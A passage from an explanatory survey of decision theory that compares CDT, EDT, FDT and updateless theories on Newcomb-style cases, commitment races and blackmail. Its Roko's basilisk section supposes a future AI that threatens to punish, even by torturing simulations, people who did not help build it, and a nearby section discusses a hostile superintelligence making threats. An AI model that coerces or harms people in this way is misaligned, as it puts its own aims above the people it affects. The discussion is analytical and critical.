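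An agent with limited time to think must also decide when to fix her policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski suggests that she think briefly, then use the beliefs she has at that point to choose a policy for how to use what she works out later. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the predictor uses the digits of a large calculation instead of a coin. The agent will pay only if she fixed her policy before she could do the calculation, but if she fixes it too early, her beliefs may still be badly wrong. Demski calls this a real trade-off and offers no principled way to choose the moment. He had also hoped that agents following UDT might choose policies that gave others a reason to cooperate, or might cooperate because they reasoned alike. By 2019, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he had concluded that UDT does not provide the concepts needed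 for coordination between several agents.

Martín Soto continued the dispute in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. Soto agreed that they can learn anything, but said the problem is deciding in advance which acts should depend on which discoveries. The more Bob's reply depends on Alice's policy, the more easily he can avoid disaster, but the more easily she can exploit him. How much his reply should depend on her policy depends on his initial beliefs, and agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that clash.

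A reader proposed a compromise in which agents ignore what they observe but use everything they calculate, so they would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubted that all agents would give up the advantage of committing before they finished calculating.

Soto argues that it is reasonable to expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find solutions humans have missed when a task's difficulty is fixed, as in beating a human at Go, but not when the task is to beat a copy of oneself, which gets harder as one improves. More intelligent bargainers will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. Their intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that they will avoid catastrophic conflict, though DiGiovanni expects that smart agents probably will.

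Dai, who first proposed UDT, has also become more doubtful. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists commitment races among several problems he believes are mostly still open. Another arises in a population where most people follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. In a prisoner's dilemma between strangers, UDT followers cooperate because their partner probably reasons as they do, while CDT followers defect and do better. Dai thinks game theory is generally more confusing for UDT followers than for CDT followers.

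### Roko's basilisk

The best-known claim that blackmail can work without causal contact is Roko's basilisk, which a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. Suppose that a powerful AI will exist and will wish people had built it sooner. It cannot change the past, but people today can predict what it would do. If its policy is to punish those who knew it might exist but did not help build it, perhaps by torturing simulations of them, then anyone who foresees this has a reason to help. An AI that followed CDT would not punish anyone, since by then it would have nothing to gain. An updateless AI might punish them if that policy looked best beforehand. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make it famous.

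The usual reply is that the AI has no reason to threaten a target who would refuse, as in the equilibrium where Alice threatens selectively and Bob refuses. This assumes that the AI considers the target's refusal before settling its own policy, and that it does not want to make an example of her. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) defends a similar reply for a civilization that wants to simulate a hostile artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that the civilization should first lock itself into refusing, and that the ASI will then see that threats are useless. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

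Another reply does not depend on who commits first. A threat can work only if the target's fear depends on what the blackmailer would do. Nobody today can predict a future AI's policy in enough detail for its actual choice to affect what they expect. The target would be just as frightened if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so the AI gains nothing by punishing her. This reply is enough for human readers of Roko's post, but it would not help agents who could read each other's code.

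## Other theories that recommend one-boxing

EDT also recommends one-boxing, so accepting one-boxing does not commit anyone to a logical decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also need cases in which EDT recommends a bad choice if they are to argue from one-boxing to FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that philosophers do not generally agree that CDT and EDT are both faulty. He knows of no case in which a properly stated CDT recommends a bad choice, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT.

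The table shows what CDT, EDT and FDT recommend in six cases, assuming that predictors are reliable and that the agent cares only about her own money and survival.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard problem** | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| **Smoking lesion** | Smoke | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke |
| **Transparent boxes, both full** | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
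| **Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city** | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| **XOR blackmail, once the letter comes** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| **Mechanical blackmail, once the letter comes** | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The standard problem supports one-boxing, but it supports EDT as much as FDT. In the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, FDT agrees with CDT, so these cases might persuade a one-boxer to give up EDT but give a two-boxer no reason to change her mind. FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in the transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and mechanical blackmail. These cases support logical theories in particular, but in each of them FDT recommends that the agent accept a loss after she has seen what the predictor did. Someone who one-boxes in the standard problem because one-boxing is good evidence of a million has no reason to accept that recommendation.

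Someone who is sure that one should one-box in the standard problem and refuse to pay the sender of the termite letter has rejected both CDT and EDT, but she need not accept FDT. If she applied EDT to whole policies, she would get FDT's answer in every row except perhaps the smoking lesion.

### Whether evidential decision theory fails

Ellery Eells developed the tickle defence in the early 1980s to show that EDT does not forbid smoking in the lesion case. The lesion can influence the agent's choice only by making her want to smoke, and she can notice that desire (the "tickle") before she chooses. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people crave cigarettes, and the lesion is present in 450 of them and in 50 of the other 500. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Then 82% of smokers have the lesion, compared with only 18% of non-smokers. But among people with the craving,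 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. An agent who knows she has the craving therefore learns nothing further from her choice about whether she has the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke.

Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, as Spohn (2012) explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. Something must lead to both the prediction and the choice, and it can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends two-boxing. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, other evidential decision theorists have also tried to bring their theory closer to causal intuitions in such problems. If the tickle defence works everywhere, EDT avoids the objection from the lesion case but no longer recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's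 problem.

An evidential one-boxer needs the defence to work for the lesion and fail for the predictor. This position is reasonable if the predictor forecasts the choice itself, because an agent may know all her desires without knowing what she will decide, whereas a predictor who has simulated her whole deliberation does know. EDT then recommends smoking and one-boxing, as FDT does, without appealing to what depends on an algorithm. But the sender of the termite letter also forecasts the choice itself, so the defence fails there too, and XOR blackmail remains a problem for EDT.

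Ahmed and Price argue that a medical case would have to be highly unusual for EDT to give the wrong advice. Schwarz defends CDT but finds their argument convincing. Ahmed answers other objections, such as those based on Arntzenius's baseball bets and Wells's game with the light, by challenging how critics describe the cases.

If Ahmed is right about the medical cases, EDT is harmless in ordinary life, and the smoking lesion gives people little reason to look for another theory. However, the rarity of cases like the smoking lesion does not show that EDT's advice in them is correct. In the termite letter case, an evidential decision theorist still has to defend paying, or choose by policy and accept updateless choice.

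In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policymaker who can make everyone follow the same decision theory and wants the highest average payoff. Let x be the money in the transparent box, z the prize in the opaque box, and Δ the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Switching everyone from EDT to CDT gains each person x but loses them Δ × z on average, so CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z, which is one in a thousand with the usual amounts.

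If the predictor bases his forecasts only on age, sex and education, the switch does not affect them, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If he also studies eye movements or brain activity, which might differ between followers of the two theories, Δ could be large. If an agent's theory completely determines the forecast, followers of EDT get $1,000,000 each and followers of CDT get $1,000. Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", on which an agent should maximize her own payoff instead of the average effect of an act across the population. It recommends two-boxing and does exactly as well as CDT.

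Sjölander assumes that the agents' beliefs are correct and that two theories that recommend the same act produce the same forecasts. On these assumptions, FDT does as well as EDT whenever it recommends one-boxing. It does better when the predictor uses only age, sex and education, because FDT treats these traits as mere signs and recommends two-boxing. The measure gives a one-boxer some reason to prefer FDT to EDT. A two-boxer can accept this, because the policymaker acts before the prediction and the agent chooses after it.

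### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier reached similar conclusions decades before FDT, starting from the prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he calls a disposition rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. A straightforward maximizer always chooses what is best for her given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided this is better for her than everyone defecting.

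Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays $2 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $3 while the other person gets nothing. Half of the population are constrained maximizers and half are straightforward maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and a straightforward maximizer tricks a constrained one into cooperating 20% of the time. In all other cases, both people defect. Constrained maximizers then average $1.30 and straightforward maximizers $1.20. If the trick worked 30% of the time, the averages would be $1.25 and $1.30, and straightforward maximizers would do better.

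Newcomb's predictor reads people much better than this, so Gauthier's test favours a disposition to one-box. To conclude that one-boxing itself is rational, he also needs the premise that acts produced by a rational disposition are rational. MacAskill rejects that premise when he criticizes FDT.

Justin Fisher finds important problems in Gauthier's formulation and offers his own in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. His rule is roughly to pick a critical point in the past and choose the act it would have been best to be disposed towards then. If the critical point comes before the prediction, the rule recommends one-boxing. Fisher argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality than CDT does. He does not think intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer either theory.

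Drescher objected that the rule recommends two-boxing if the predictor filled the box before the agent was born, since she had no dispositions then. A defender replied that one can move the critical point further back, to whatever later gave rise to her dispositions. Timeless and updateless decision theory do not need this change, because on these theories the predictor can run the agent's computation before she exists.

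Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed both Gauthier and Fisher, because FDT closely resembles their theories. He also objects to recommending one-boxing on the grounds that it pays to be a one-boxer. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. If the predictions are perfect, being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the new one. Being a one-boxer therefore pays only if the original problem makes up at least slightly more than half of the encounters.

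A reader replied to Schwarz that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, which resembles Newcomb's problem. This is a good practical reason to be trustworthy, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which predictors an agent is likely to meet. Schwarz doubts that real cases of trust are Newcomb problems, since most people also care about integrity and each other.

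### A program that chooses its own odds

The idea of choosing a disposition also appears in machine learning research. Standard learning programs are designed on the assumption that their environment responds to their actions, not to the policy behind them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents who cannot assign a probability to every possibility. Such an agent considers a set of hypotheses, compares the lowest expected payoff each policy has under any of them, and chooses the policy for which that payoff is highest.

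The experimenters tested their program on a small Newcomb problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program chose a probability of one-boxing, which the predictor could read. A predictor with 100% accuracy forecast one-boxing with that same probability, and one with 50% accuracy guessed at random. Over 1,000 episodes, the program two-boxed when the accuracy was below 55% and one-boxed when it was above. This is the best possible policy, since both choices pay $5.50 on average at 55%.

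The experiment shows that the program works, but it gives no reason to prefer infra-Bayesianism to EDT, which would switch at the same accuracy. Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They did not run CDT or EDT programs for comparison. They say their program one-boxes for the correct reason while EDT misrepresents the causes at work, but they support this claim by argument, not with the results.

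### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

Spohn tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it was "self-pitying" to complain that irrationality is rewarded. He distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it, which he defines as the agent's whole state of mind, including her beliefs, desires and intention. If she decides before the prediction is made, her decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to one-box then has the best effects, because it causes the predictor to fill the box. Every cause comes before its effects, so Spohn considers this ordinary causal reasoning.

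Spohn thinks the toxin puzzle makes the point more clearly. An agent who has not decided by midnight has no reason to drink the next day. But the billionaire pays for a decision made before midnight, and for Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An agent who decides to drink wins the money and then drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

Spohn does not always recommend the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, as his treatment of smoking shows. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that someone with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke. He believes Newcomb's problem is like the second case, because the agent's own decision produces the forecast.

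However, the agent in Newcomb's problem usually hears about the boxes only when they are in front of her, so she seems to decide after the prediction. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may only discover this when she deliberates. Similarly, people have a settled belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if nobody has ever asked them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

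The comparison explains how someone could be committed without having thought about the problem, but it does not cover an agent who was still undecided when the predictor examined her. Her decision comes too late to influence the prediction, so Spohn's own reasoning supports two-boxing in her case. His argument also does not apply to two prisoners who think alike, because neither one's decision causes the other's. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn but also recommends one-boxing, using causal models that include knowledge of non-causal connections.

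### Players who foresee each other perfectly

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies one-boxing to games in which people move in turn. It assumes that the players foresee each other perfectly, and would also have foreseen any other choice, whereas game theorists usually hold the other players' strategies fixed when they ask whether someone could do better. The players exclude every outcome that one of them would have prevented if he had foreseen it, then play towards the outcome that remains.

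In one of their examples, Peter can end the game, which leaves him and Mary with nothing, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. By the usual reasoning, Mary would betray him, so Peter ends the game. Under the new rule, Mary cannot betray him, because Peter would have foreseen it and ended the game before her turn. He therefore trusts her, and she cooperates. Mary is in much the same position as the hitchhiker who has reached the city and who, under this rule, pays.

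Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome remains in every finite game of this kind, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The proof assumes that there are no chance events, that players see all earlier moves, and that they are never indifferent between two outcomes. It therefore does not cover a predictor who is right only 99% of the time.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends the idea to players who choose without seeing each other's moves, though such games may have no equilibrium of this kind. He also compares his calculation for Newcomb's problem with those of CDT and EDT. Like CDT's, his calculation depends on what would happen if the agent chose differently, but it assumes that the prediction would still have been correct. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, as they are under EDT with a perfect predictor. Fourny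 thinks the problem leaves open what the prediction would have been if the agent had chosen differently, and that each side makes its own assumption. He does not accuse two-boxers of irrationality. His theory therefore shows what follows from the one-boxer's assumption but gives a two-boxer no reason to accept that assumption.

Theories that recommend one-boxing can still differ on blackmail. Suppose mechanical blackmail is treated as a game in which the blackmailer moves first, either starting the program or doing nothing. If he starts it, the victim pays or refuses. He would not start the program if he foresaw a refusal, so the rule excludes refusal, just as it excluded Mary's betrayal. He then chooses between doing nothing and receiving $1,000, so he starts the program and the victim pays. FDT also uses the fact that he threatens only people he expects to pay, but it recommends that she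 refuse.
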